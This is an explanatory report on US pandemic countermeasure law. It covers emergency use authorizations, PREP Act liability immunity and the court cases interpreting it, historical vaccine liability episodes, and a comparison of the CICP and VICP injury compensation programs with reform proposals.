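The emergency law cannot explain most of the vaccines' speed, because developing and testing Pfizer's vaccine took most of the ten months before its EUA.

Drugs followed a similar pattern. In *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19*, Katayama and Shikano (2025) used FDA review documents and trial registries to reconstruct the timelines of fourteen treatments, not including hydroxychloroquine. The treatments received EUAs between 92 and 1,154 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020. FDA review took between 15 and 271 of those days, and trials took up much of the time for many of the products. A new drug normally takes about nine years from its first clinical study to approval, and about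 eight of those years would remain even if FDA review were instant.

Earlier research is often credited with much of the acceleration. Scientists had worked on mRNA vaccines and other coronaviruses for years, which helps explain how Pfizer's vaccine reached its first trial participants by April. For treatments, the editorial *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation* says previous clinical data saved the most time. It reports that already approved drugs needed a median of 1.5 submitted studies, compared with 6 for new drugs.

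Fewer studies did not reliably mean an earlier EUA, however. By Katayama and Shikano's dates, the new antibody bamlanivimab took 284 days, while baricitinib and anakinra, both already approved for arthritis, took 294 days and more than 1,000 days. Remdesivir, which had already been through trials against Ebola, was the fastest by a wide margin. There were only fourteen products, and companies began testing some much later than others, so the evidence is too mixed to show how many months the earlier research saved.

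High infection rates also sped up the trials, because a vaccine trial cannot show efficacy until enough participants have caught the disease. If infections had been half as common, Pfizer's trial would have taken roughly twice as long to collect its 170 cases, which could easily have added months. Still higher infection rates would not have saved much more time, though, because the FDA also wanted two months of safety follow-up.

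Advance purchase and parallel manufacturing shorten the time between authorization and vaccination. A company that waits for authorization before building up production will have little to sell once it is granted. If a government commits early to buying doses, the company can start production before it knows the trial result, because it stands to lose less if the vaccine fails. Without early production like Pfizer's, an EUA in December 2020 would have protected few people that winter, although such production does not make the trial evidence arrive any sooner.

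Pfizer's vaccine received full approval 255 days after its EUA, so the EUA saved at most a little over eight months. The actual saving was probably smaller, since Pfizer and the FDA would presumably have worked on full approval sooner if an EUA had not been available.

The law may also have shortened some of the trials. Because an EUA requires less evidence than approval, many drug companies could apply with interim results. In the timelines, this saving appears as faster research, although it came partly from the legal standard. The saving was smaller for the COVID-19 vaccines, because the FDA asked for much more evidence than the law required.

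The EU has no EUA, but it moved nearly as fast using a conditional marketing authorization, which lasts a year, can be renewed, and lets the company supply some of the evidence later. Its regulator reviewed Pfizer's vaccine in 21 days, the same time the FDA took. Both the application and the authorization came ten days later than in the United States. A country needs some lawful way to act on early evidence, but that law does not seem to have to be structured like section 564.

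## What does the PREP Act protect, and whom?

The PREP Act provides the immunity from lawsuits that an EUA does not, and it protects almost everyone involved, from the company that makes a vaccine to the student who injects it. Judge Hartz (2026) lists five conditions for this immunity in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*. The health secretary must have issued a declaration, the defendant must be a covered person, the product must be a covered countermeasure, the claim must be for a "loss," and the loss must have a causal relationship with the product's use. Courts have argued most about the causal relationship.

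### What the declaration settles

In the declaration, the secretary recommends activities, such as making, testing or administering a product, and states that immunity applies to them. Under the U.S. Code, the declaration must specify the disease, period, population and geographic area for each countermeasure. It can also limit immunity to products obtained through a particular channel, such as government distribution.

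The secretary has broad discretion. The statute requires the secretary to weigh only the desirability of encouraging the product's development and use. The secretary must explain the decision to Congress within 30 days, but no federal or state court may review it. A later amendment can narrow the immunity for future doses but not for doses already given.

HHS used this freedom mostly to widen the COVID-19 declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025). The original March 2020 declaration applied everywhere and covered any drug, vaccine, test or device used against the disease. But covered activities had to relate to a federal contract or agreement, or be part of a response that a federal, state, tribal or local authority had authorized. By December 2024, HHS had amended the declaration twelve times. One amendment added routine childhood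 vaccines, because HHS believed the pandemic had reduced vaccination rates and would lead to outbreaks of other diseases. Another let dentists, veterinarians and supervised students give COVID-19 vaccines, usually after some training.

The limits on place and population apply only to planners and to people who administer a product, and even they keep their immunity if they could reasonably have believed that the patient was within the limits. Manufacturers and distributors keep theirs regardless of who receives the product or where. The limits on time and disease apply to everyone, although courts presume that a product given during the declared period was for the declared disease unless someone shows otherwise.

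### The people and products covered

The covered persons are the United States itself and four other groups, together with their officials, agents and employees:

- Manufacturers, including their contractors, suppliers and parent companies, and anyone who licensed them the intellectual property they used.
- Distributors, from air carriers to retail pharmacies.
- Program planners, meaning state, local and tribal governments and other people who run a program to supply or administer countermeasures, set its policy, advise it or lend it a building. HHS's general counsel took the view that a private business could qualify.
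- Qualified persons, meaning health professionals whom state law allows to prescribe, administer or dispense the product, and anyone else the secretary adds.

The broadest category of covered countermeasure is the "qualified pandemic or epidemic product." A drug, biological product or device must have a qualifying purpose, such as treating a pandemic disease, limiting its harm or treating the side effects of another countermeasure. It must also be FDA-approved, exempted for research or authorized under an EUA. Products with an EUA are also a separate category, as are countermeasures against specified biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Congress added certain respirators in 2020.

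An EUA gives a new product the legal status it needs for immunity, but a PREP Act declaration must also cover the product. The COVID-19 declaration was broad enough to make this second step nearly automatic, so HHS did not have to name Pfizer's vaccine to protect it.

The legal status requirement excludes some products. In March 2020, the FDA let antibody tests onto the market without review, and their makers apparently had no immunity unless a test had one of the other kinds of legal status. HHS's general counsel argued that immunity extended to any product a person "reasonably could have believed" was covered, but that opinion isn't binding, and the statute has no such allowance for products.

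An FDA-approved drug does not need an EUA, even when a doctor prescribes it for a new disease. In the Second Circuit's *Waters v. Kory* (2026), the drug was prednisone, a common steroid that the patient had also been taking for gout. His estate conceded that prednisone was a covered countermeasure when a doctor prescribed it for COVID-19.

### Any type of loss

The Act defines a loss as "any type of loss," including death, injury, the fear of injury, property damage and business interruption. Brianne Dressen's lawsuit against AstraZeneca tested how broad this definition is. In November 2020 she joined a trial of the company's COVID-19 vaccine and signed a consent form in which the company promised to pay for treatment of injuries the vaccine caused. The form also warned that federal law might limit her right to sue. She suffered debilitating injuries, and when the company refused her request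 for care and compensation, she sued it for breach of contract.

The trial court let her case go ahead, reasoning that a broken promise, not a vaccine, had caused her loss. According to the defense lawyers at Reed Smith, in *Tenth Circuit Holds That PREP Act Preempts Vaccine Breach of Contract Claim* (2026), it was the only court in the country to allow any theory of liability against the maker of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Tenth Circuit reversed in July 2026. Hartz pointed out that less than two months before the PREP Act, Congress had passed an immunity law for gun manufacturers that expressly exempted contract claims, so the lack of a similar exemption in the PREP Act suggested that Congress did not intend one.

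Dressen may still win, because the appeals court told the trial court to consider whether AstraZeneca waived its immunity by making the promise. If making the promise did not waive immunity, a company can recruit volunteers with a promise of payment that they cannot enforce in court. That result is harsh, but it follows fairly directly from the Act's phrase "all claims for loss."

### Willful misconduct

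The only exception to the immunity is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Someone who is ill for a month but recovers completely at home has no claim, even if willful misconduct caused the illness.

A plaintiff must prove all three elements of willful misconduct against each defendant. The defendant must have acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose" and "knowingly without legal or factual justification," and must have disregarded a known or obvious risk that made it highly probable that the harm would outweigh the benefit. The Act requires courts to treat this as a stricter standard than negligence or recklessness. A company that rushed its testing and missed an obvious danger would probably have been reckless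 at most. The plaintiff must also have "clear and convincing" evidence, while most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

Even a defendant who seems to fit this definition may have a complete defense:

- Planners and qualified persons are safe if they followed the health secretary's directions or recommendations on using the product and if the secretary or a health authority received notice of the injury within seven days of their discovering it.
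- Manufacturers and distributors are safe if the conduct was subject to FDA regulation, unless the government has taken enforcement action over it and obtained a penalty or other remedy.

The second defense covers most of what a drug company does, so an injured person usually cannot win unless federal officials have acted first. Revoking an EUA counts as enforcement only if the reason was willful misconduct. The FDA revoked the EUA for hydroxychloroquine because of new evidence about the drug, so that revocation would not have helped an injured patient win.

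The procedure is also demanding. The injured person must first apply to the CICP, the federal compensation fund, and cannot sue after accepting its money. The suit must go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., wherever the injury happened. The complaint must detail the facts behind each element, and the plaintiff must file it with medical records and a sworn statement in which a doctor who did not treat the patient explains why the product caused the injury. The plaintiff must describe the defendant's wrongful purpose without the internal documents most likely to reveal it, because the plaintiff gets no access to them until the court has refused to dismiss the case and any appeal from that refusal is over.

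Very few people have sued for willful misconduct under the PREP Act. In *Sookra v. Pfizer Inc*, Judge Millett (2026) mentions only two earlier cases. The Sookras' fourteen-year-old daughter died of heart failure in December 2021, four months after her second dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The medical examiner attributed the heart failure to an inflamed heart muscle and also noted a COVID-19 infection. Her parents sued Pfizer and federal health officials for willful misconduct. They also brought ordinary tort claims against Pfizer, the officials, her doctor and his practice.

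A single judge dismissed the federal claims against Pfizer because the parents had not first applied for compensation, and those against the officials because of the government's general immunity from suit. In July 2026 the appeals court set the dismissal aside because the PREP Act requires a panel of three judges to rule on motions to dismiss. Millett knew of no other statute with quite this arrangement. More than two and a half years after the parents first went to court, a panel still had to decide whether to dismiss the case.

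### Preemption and the nursing-home cases

Most of the suits the Act blocks arise under state law, so the immunity is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A separate clause stops states from enforcing requirements for a covered countermeasure that differ from or conflict with the Act's own. HHS relied on this clause in 2020 to let pharmacists give childhood vaccines in states whose laws did not allow it.

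Nursing homes also tried to use preemption to move lawsuits from state to federal court. A defendant normally can't do this just because federal law provides a defense. The exception is "complete" preemption, where Congress has replaced a state claim with an exclusively federal one, so courts treat the claim as federal from the start.

In the Third Circuit's *Estate of Joseph Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings, LLC* (2021), the families of four people who had died of COVID-19 sued two New Jersey nursing homes for negligence. They alleged, among other things, that the homes had not provided protective equipment and had let in visitors and staff without masks or temperature checks. The homes moved the cases to federal court, but the Third Circuit held that the cases belonged in state court. Congress had made only willful misconduct claims exclusively federal, and the families were alleging negligence.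 The court also held that the compensation fund did not turn a negligence suit into a federal case.

HHS had asserted in an amendment to its declaration that the Act completely preempted state law, and the nursing homes asked the judges to defer to that view. The judges refused because Congress had not given HHS authority to decide which cases federal courts may hear. The secretary's power over the declaration is nearly immune from review, but it does not include interpreting the rest of the statute for the courts.

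Other appeals courts mostly agreed. In *Solomon v. St. Joseph Hospital* (2023), a patient who developed a severe pressure ulcer blamed the hospital for failing to turn him and care for his skin, according to Public Citizen's page on the case. The Second Circuit held that only willful misconduct claims were completely preempted, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief for the opposite view. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit refused to let nursing homes elsewhere use the special appeal route that the Act provides for willful misconduct cases in Washington. When a nursing home tried again in 2024, the Third Circuit held that *Maglioli* had already resolved the home's arguments.

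These rulings settled only where the families could sue, and a nursing home can still claim immunity in state court. The underlying dispute was whether the Act covers inaction. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021) warned that the broad reading would extend the Act from injuries caused by products to failures to use any product. HHS had also encouraged that reading, stating in December 2020 that immunity could apply to a decision not to give someone a countermeasure, such as when supplies were scarce.

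Courts have accepted this argument when officials rationed vaccines, but generally not when facilities neglected to protect people. Oregon gave correctional officers priority over prison inmates for vaccines, and inmates sued the governor and the head of the state health authority. In *Maney v. Brown*, Judge Sung (2024) held for the Ninth Circuit that both officials were immune. Deciding who gets scarce doses first is part of administering a vaccine, according to The Bulletin's *Oregon’s governor immune from liability stemming from COVID-19 vaccine prioritization decisions* (2024). But several appeals courts have held that the Act does not bar a claim that a facility simply failed to vaccinate people or require masks. Defendants must also support their claim to immunity with evidence. In an Oklahoma wrongful death case, Justice Jett (2025) denied immunity because the defendants had not shown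 that the loss was causally related to anyone's use of a countermeasure.

### *Waters v. Kory* and the causal link

On August 26, 2026, the Second Circuit considered the case of a patient who had received a countermeasure and died of its side effects. Edward Waters caught COVID-19 in late 2021, and Pierre Kory, a doctor who saw him only remotely, prescribed prednisone. High doses can cause stomach ulcers, especially in older people, so doctors often add a second drug to prevent them. A hospital that treated Waters for four days gave him such a drug. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, Kory then prescribed more prednisone without the protective drug. Waters developed a perforated ulcer and died of organ failure.

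His estate sued for negligence and for failing to obtain informed consent. The trial judge allowed both claims, treating the missing stomach drug as a cause of death separate from the prednisone. The Second Circuit reversed and held that Kory was immune.

The estate had argued that immunity applies only if the countermeasure was the sole cause of the loss. The full opinion, reproduced by LAW.co (2026), gives three main reasons for rejecting this. The Act covers losses connected with labeling, packaging and licensing, which could rarely be the sole cause of an injury. It also covers drugs that treat another drug's side effects, where the first drug is always part of the cause. Finally, it covers losses merely "relating to" a countermeasure's use. Waters needed the missing stomach drug only because he was taking prednisone, so leaving it out was not an independent cause.

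The judges cited the Ninth Circuit's view in *Hampton v. California* (2023) that the countermeasure must at least have played "some role" in the injury, and agreed that a loose connection with the surrounding events is not enough. They did not decide how weak a causal link can be.

*Waters* and *Maglioli* are compatible, although *Waters* favored the defendant and *Maglioli* favored the plaintiffs. *Maglioli* was about which court should hear a case. That question did not arise in *Waters* because the parties came from different states, so the case could be in federal court anyway. The facts also differed, since the nursing-home families complained mainly about a failure to take precautions.

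Still, *Waters* shows how much ordinary malpractice the Act can cover. Prednisone was not developed hastily, and its risk to the stomach was well known. If Kory had made the same mistake while treating Waters's gout, the estate could have sued him for negligence. It is hard to see why doctors would have needed immunity to prescribe a familiar steroid with the usual precautions. The court probably read the text correctly, though, because the Act does not distinguish new products from old ones or unavoidable injuries from careless ones.

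### One patient and three defendants

Suppose that in January 2021 a woman goes to a pharmacy for a COVID-19 vaccine that has an EUA. She writes on her form that she is severely allergic to one of the ingredients, but the pharmacist does not read it. A state official has told pharmacies to shorten the waiting period after each injection to keep the line moving, so she is alone in her car when the reaction starts. She survives with permanent brain damage. She sues the manufacturer for an inadequate warning, and she sues the pharmacist and the official for negligence.

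Several elements are the same for each defendant. A declaration was in force, the vaccine was a covered countermeasure, the pharmacist gave it to prevent the declared disease, and brain damage is a loss.

**The manufacturer.** The company is a covered person, and her complaint about the warning concerns labeling, which the Act protects. Her claim fails even if the warning was plainly inadequate. Suing for breach of contract would not help, at least in the Tenth Circuit, unless the company had waived its immunity. To use the exception, she would need something like proof that executives knew the vaccine was likely to do more harm than good and hid this for a wrongful purpose. Because the FDA regulates labeling, the government would also need to have taken successful enforcement action over it.

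**The pharmacist.** A licensed pharmacist is a qualified person if state law or the declaration allows him to give the vaccine, and the pharmacy is immune too, as a distributor. The injection caused the reaction, which is a stronger causal link than the Act requires. The estate in *Waters* lost after blaming a missing precaution, much as the patient would blame the unread form. According to the defendants' *Brief in Opposition* (2025), Maine's highest court also found immunity from state tort claims over a child's COVID-19 vaccination. The pharmacist might lose the special defense for following federal recommendations, since ignoring a known allergy would presumably violate them. But the patient would still have to prove that he meant to do wrong, and he was only careless.

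The **state official** is a program planner, a category that includes state employees who set policy for a vaccination program. His instruction to shorten the wait contributed to her injury, and after *Maney* a court would very likely treat that instruction as part of administering the vaccine. According to Courthouse News Service's report on the same decision, rewriting the complaint as a civil rights claim would not avoid the immunity. If his instruction contradicted federal advice, he too would lose the special defense, but wanting a faster line is not a wrongful purpose.

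If a federal trial judge wrongly let any of these claims proceed, the defendant could generally appeal without waiting for a verdict. The Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits all allow this because the Act protects people from being sued, not just from having to pay. If the appeal succeeded, the plaintiff could still apply to the CICP, but she would have no other remedy.

Small changes to the facts could restore her right to sue. If she had slipped on a wet floor on her way out, the vaccine would have played no role in her injury, and she could probably bring an ordinary negligence claim against the pharmacy. If the pharmacist had carelessly sent her away without a dose and she had then caught COVID-19, she could probably sue him, unless he was following the state's rules on who should be vaccinated first.

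## Do liability shields get products out faster, and who pays people who are harmed?

Protection from lawsuits can persuade a reluctant company to supply a vaccine, but nobody seems to have measured how much time the PREP Act's immunity saved during COVID-19. By June 2026, the compensation fund that accompanies the immunity had received more than 14,000 claims for injuries from COVID-19 countermeasures and had paid 60.

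The immunity and the fund form a bargain in which injured people give up their lawsuits and the government is supposed to pay those who are seriously hurt. One argument for this bargain is fairness, because someone injured in a vaccination campaign was harmed by an effort that protects other people. But the bargain is fair only if companies need the protection and the fund actually pays injured people.

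### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

The best evidence that companies need liability protection comes from the swine flu program of 1976. The federal government asked manufacturers for 200 million doses, nearly enough for every American, and Congress provided $135 million. The companies were able to make the vaccine but could not get insurance for it. Neustadt and Fineberg's study for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978) describes months of negotiation. The hardest coverage to get was for "excess" losses, those above $12.5 million for each manufacturer. On July 30 the insurers decided they could not cover the companies on any terms.

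Nobody had yet found anything wrong with the vaccine. The insurers' difficulty was probably that they could not price the risk of an unknown side effect in such a large population, and even groundless lawsuits cost money to defend.

Congress passed a law within two weeks, partly because people briefly feared that an outbreak of a deadly respiratory illness in Philadelphia was swine flu (it was Legionnaires' disease). The law made the federal government the defendant in place of the manufacturers. Injured people could still sue, and the government could then try to recover some of its costs from the companies. With their exposure limited, the manufacturers obtained $230 million of liability insurance, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*.

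Vaccination began in October and stopped in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the final total at over 45 million, about a fifth of the population, with roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 extra cases.

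The claims were large and slow to resolve. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000 claims seeking about $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. By January 1981, GAO counted 1,384 lawsuits. Courts had dismissed 129, and 98 had ended in settlements or judgments worth about $8.3 million, an average of about $85,000 each. The other 1,157 were still pending, so the final total was higher.

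The insurers' withdrawal shows that a lack of liability insurance can delay a vaccination program even when manufacturers are willing to supply the vaccine. It is weaker evidence for the PREP Act, because Congress only had to move liability to the government, not abolish it, to get the vaccine delivered in 1976.

A similar problem arose in the 1980s, when lawsuits over an older whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which limits lawsuits over routine vaccines and compensates injured people through a special court process. GAO's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) had urged Congress to settle a national liability policy before the next mass immunization, but Congress did not settle one for emergency products until 2005.

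### The smallpox vaccinations of 2003

Before that, the government tried protecting the suppliers first and dealing with the injured later. In late 2002, officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might release smallpox, so they planned to start by vaccinating about 500,000 health workers. From January 24, 2003, the Homeland Security Act shielded the vaccine's manufacturers and the hospitals and staff who gave it from liability. An injured person could bring a claim only against the federal government, and only for negligence.

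Smallpox vaccine contains a live virus and can cause serious reactions even when it is made and given carefully. A nurse who had such a reaction would have had no negligence claim, and whether workers' compensation would cover her depended on her state. Health workers' unions objected, and many hospitals declined to take part.

Congress created a compensation program on April 30. It covered medical costs and paid up to $50,000 a year for lost pay and about $262,000 for a death. By the end of the year, fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers had accepted the vaccine, about 8% of the target, most of them before the compensation law passed.

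There is little evidence that earlier compensation would have led more volunteers to get vaccinated. Vaccinations did not pick up after Congress acted, but by then volunteers had other reasons to refuse. Reports of heart problems after vaccination had appeared in March, and the invasion of Iraq had turned up no smallpox. Compensation might have made more difference in January. It is fairly clear that the liability shield for suppliers did not reassure the people who were asked to take the vaccine.

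### The effects of immunity on speed and care

No published study appears to isolate the effect of PREP Act immunity on supply. Such a study would be hard to do because the COVID-19 declaration was so broad that it left no unprotected companies for comparison. Vaccine makers also had government purchase contracts and the prospect of an EUA, and either could explain why they went ahead.

A liability shield already in force in 1976 would probably have saved the weeks that officials spent on insurance that summer. In 2020, immunity was in place before the first trial participant received Pfizer's vaccine, so a liability dispute could not delay it. Without the PREP Act, Congress would presumably have passed a similar law during the trials, so the Act probably saved little or no time on vaccines.

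Immunity probably mattered more for products that hospitals needed within weeks. Respirators are the clearest case. The original Act did not fully cover masks designed for industrial use, and some companies were reluctant to sell them to hospitals. In March 2020 Congress added a category for certain respirators approved by the federal workplace safety institute, according to the Congressional Research Service. The companies' reluctance is evidence that they wanted protection, but it does not show that they would have refused anything less than total immunity.

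The main economic objection to immunity is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for a mistake. No study appears to have isolated this effect for the PREP Act either. The danger presumably depends on who else checks the product. In 1977, GAO suggested that the government might take on all the liability for vaccines, provided officials kept rigorously testing and approving every lot. In 2020, Pfizer similarly had to submit quality results before distributing each lot.

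Nobody reviews a doctor's individual prescriptions in that way. The threat of a lawsuit therefore plays a larger part in keeping doctors careful about mistakes like the missing stomach drug alleged in *Waters v. Kory*. The PREP Act gives doctors and vaccine makers much the same immunity. A company that supplied AI safeguards would usually be more like the doctor, because no regulator tests its product before release.

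### How the CICP works

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency within HHS, runs the fund, which is called the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). The woman in the earlier example, who suffered brain damage after a pharmacist overlooked her allergy, would have to apply to the CICP.

Someone harmed by a vaccine must file a claim within one year of receiving it, according to GAO. Because the year starts at the injection rather than at the injury or diagnosis, someone whose illness appears slowly can lose much of that time before knowing there is anything to claim for.

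She must also supply the evidence. HRSA tells applicants that the program will not contact their doctors or hospitals or pay for copies of their records. The injury must be serious, which generally means it led to a hospital stay or a significant loss of function. She does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but she must show that the vaccine directly caused the injury, and falling ill soon after the injection is not enough. The proof must be "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence."

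Claims are easier to prove for products that have an injury table. HHS publishes these tables, which list injuries the program will presume a countermeasure caused if they appeared within a set time. It has published one for pandemic influenza countermeasures, but HRSA's *CICP Fact Sheet* says there is not yet one for COVID-19.

If she succeeds, the fund pays reasonable medical expenses that nobody else has reimbursed, along with lost employment income. If she had died, her survivors could have claimed a death benefit. The fund pays nothing for pain and suffering or legal fees. If HHS turns her down, no court can review the decision.

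These rules are hardest on people injured by new products. To be compensated, a person injured by a vaccine needs compelling evidence that it directly caused the injury, even though the FDA may have authorized the vaccine on early evidence. The claim is due within twelve months, but researchers may take years to confirm a rare side effect.

### What the CICP has paid

The program received 491 claims in its first decade, before COVID-19, and 13,333 in response to the pandemic, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). GAO found that it had decided only a quarter of all its claims by June 2024. It has moved faster since, and by June 2026 it had decided just over half.

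HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,152 claims for COVID-19 products as of June 1, including 11,055 for vaccines. HRSA had decided 7,407 claims and found 109 of them, about 1.5%, eligible. It had paid 60 of these and was still working out the benefits for 45. The other four claimants had no losses that the program covers.

HRSA rejected most of the 7,298 denied COVID-19 claims without ruling on their medical merits. It rejected 2,944 because the medical records it had requested did not arrive and 2,633 because the claim was late, together about three-quarters of the denials. Another 264 did not involve a covered product or did not specify one. HRSA rejected the remaining 1,457 for lack of proof or because the injury did not qualify. About 7% of the claims judged on their medical merits succeeded.

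By June 2024 the program had paid nearly $6.5 million on 51 claims, mostly for the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine, as MedPage Today reported. The average was roughly $127,000, but payments varied widely. A list from HRSA (2025) includes $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome and $182.20 for a shoulder injury. Payments can be this small because the fund covers only losses that an insurer or employer has not already covered, and pays nothing for the injury itself.

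### The comparison with routine vaccines

Someone injured by a measles vaccine or an ordinary flu shot can use the VICP instead. They file a petition against the health secretary, and officials called special masters in the US Court of Federal Claims decide it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An excise tax on vaccines pays for the awards, whereas the CICP depends on emergency appropriations from Congress.

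The VICP's figures run to August 1, 2026, and come from HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026).

| | CICP | VICP |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Countermeasures under a PREP Act declaration | Most routine vaccines |
| Who decides | HHS | Special masters, subject to court review |
| Time limit for injuries | One year | Three years |
| Pain and suffering | Nothing | Up to $250,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | Not covered | Usually covered, even if the claim fails |
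| Claims decided | 8,004 | 26,670 |
| Successful claims | 149 (2%) | 13,310 (50%) |

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) has paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988, including legal costs. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that were decided, 74% succeeded. There were about two successful petitions for every million doses distributed. An average case takes two to three years.

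The gap in success rates exaggerates how much harsher the CICP is. Lawyers have a reason to screen out hopeless VICP cases, while CICP applicants mostly file on their own and often miss the deadline. Three-quarters of the successful VICP petitions since 2006 involved flu vaccines, whose side effects doctors have studied for decades. The VICP also dismissed more than 4,300 claims in 2011 and 2012, most of them alleging that vaccines had caused autism.

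But the two programs also treat doubt about causation differently, which probably explains a good part of the gap. About 60% of VICP compensation comes from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A petitioner with a plausible but unproven case can therefore often get some compensation from the VICP, but gets none from the CICP.

A serious argument for the CICP's strictness is that in any mass vaccination campaign, some people will fall ill by coincidence in the weeks after vaccination. Epidemiologists faced this problem in 1976, when they had to work out whether Guillain-Barré syndrome was more common than usual among vaccinated people or whether doctors were just looking harder for it. A fund that accepted timing as proof would pay for many illnesses that the product did not cause, and opponents of vaccination could cite each payment as an official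 admission that the vaccine caused harm. The CICP also covers drugs, tests and devices, which the VICP does not, and it is open to people injured by a product only days old.

HRSA (2025) describes the program's aim as "timely, uniform, and adequate compensation." A strict standard of causation is compatible with that aim. The one-year deadline and the refusal to request records are much harder to defend, because neither helps separate real injuries from coincidences. The delays are even harder to defend. In June 2026, more than three years after the public health emergency ended, 6,745 COVID-19 claims were still undecided.

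### Proposals to change the bargain

HHS plans to publish an injury table for COVID-19 countermeasures. *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, reported in July 2026 that the proposed table was due in November, with public comments until January 2027. No proposal appears to have come out by early December.

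An injury table would help people whose claims depend on proving causation, but not those who cannot produce their records. The injury most likely to be listed is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the vaccines cause in rare cases, particularly in young men. The table's value would depend on which injuries it listed. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made, and a table that included poorly supported injuries would compensate people for harm the vaccine did not cause. The rule does, however, commit HHS to the same demanding standard of evidence that individual applicants must meet.

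A bill from Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, would move COVID-19 vaccine claims into the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. It would also appoint more special masters, extend the time limit for filing injury claims from three years to five, and raise the $250,000 caps on compensation for death and for pain and suffering. Congress set those caps in 1986 and has never raised them. Each would now have to be about $750,000 to keep up with inflation.

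The law professor Dorit Reiss argues for the bill in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*. She describes the 1986 compromise as giving manufacturers and doctors limited protection from lawsuits and giving injured people an easier way to get paid. Petitioners must still show that a vaccine caused their injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was negligent. She thinks the compromise was sound but that Congress has neglected to maintain it. On this view, the CICP is flawed because it protects companies more broadly than the VICP does and gives injured people much less in return.

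The additional special masters are essential to the plan because the VICP already has a backlog. It decided 1,307 petitions in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate the COVID-19 claims now pending would take it about five years, even if nobody filed another petition. Some of those claims concern drugs and devices, however, and would presumably stay in the CICP. Earlier bills to reform the VICP have all failed.

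Representatives Thomas Massie and Paul Gosar introduced the PREP Repeal Act in July 2025, which would retroactively abolish both the immunity and the compensation fund. Massie argues that Americans should be able to seek justice when products the government mandated injure them. *Reps. Massie and Gosar Target PREP Act's Liability Shield for Pandemic Products*, an article supporting the bill in the John Birch Society's magazine, The New American, also argues that HHS has too many roles, since it declares the emergency and decides who is immune and who gets paid.

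The complaint about HHS's roles is fair, and the lack of court review makes it stronger. Letting courts review CICP decisions would address much of the complaint without changing the immunity. Retroactive repeal would give companies that had relied on the immunity little reason to trust such a promise in the next emergency. It might not help injured people much either, because they would have to prove a defect or negligence as well as causation. Reiss notes that most people who sued vaccine makers before 1986 lost.

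## Who declares the emergency, and what ends it?

The US health secretary makes all three kinds of federal declaration that mattered for COVID-19, but each kind has a different purpose and ends in a different way. The general public health emergency ended in May 2023. The EUA declarations will end in December 2026 and June 2027, and PREP Act immunity is due to last until the end of 2029.

### Three kinds of declaration

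| | General public health emergency | EUA declaration | PREP Act declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Lets HHS make grants, sign contracts and support investigations | Lets the FDA authorize unapproved products | Protects covered persons from most lawsuits |
| Threat required | An existing emergency | An actual or potential emergency, or a material threat | An existing emergency, or a credible risk of one |
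| Duration | 90 days, renewable | Until the secretary ends it | Until a date or event the secretary chooses, plus a wind-down period |

The general emergency expires after 90 days unless the secretary extends it, while an EUA declaration generally continues until the secretary ends it, according to the FDA's *FAQs* page. A PREP Act declaration must state when immunity will end, though the secretary can change that date by publishing an amendment.

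Each declaration rests on its own finding under its own provision, so ending one leaves the others in force. This is true even of the "public health emergency," though its name suggests that everything else depends on it. For COVID-19 the sequence was as follows.

| Date | Declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2020 | General | Secretary declares the emergency, effective January 27 |
| February 4 to March 27, 2020 | EUA | Secretary makes four declarations, for tests, respirators, other devices, and drugs and biological products |
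| March 10, 2020 | PREP Act | Secretary grants immunity, effective February 4 |
| March 15, 2023 | EUA | Secretary adds a potential emergency to the original finding |
| May 9, 2023 | PREP Act | Secretary extends immunity to December 2024 |
| May 11, 2023 | General | Emergency ends after 13 renewals |
| January 1, 2025 | PREP Act | Extension to December 31, 2029 takes effect |
| June 29, 2026 | EUA | Secretary decides to end all four declarations |
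| December 26, 2026 | EUA | Three device declarations end |
| June 29, 2027 | EUA | Declaration for drugs and biological products ends |

Most of the dates up to 2025 come from HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024).

The March 2023 change kept the EUAs in effect. The original finding, from February 2020, was that an emergency existed. Eight weeks before the general emergency ended, Secretary Xavier Becerra added that there was also a "significant potential" for one. HHS's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023) gives his reasons: the virus was still evolving, some antibody treatments might stop working, and a variant could eventually escape the vaccines' protection against severe disease. It also states that, with the new wording, HHS would not need to make another determination once the actual emergency was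 over. In May he similarly based the PREP Act declaration on a credible risk of a future emergency.

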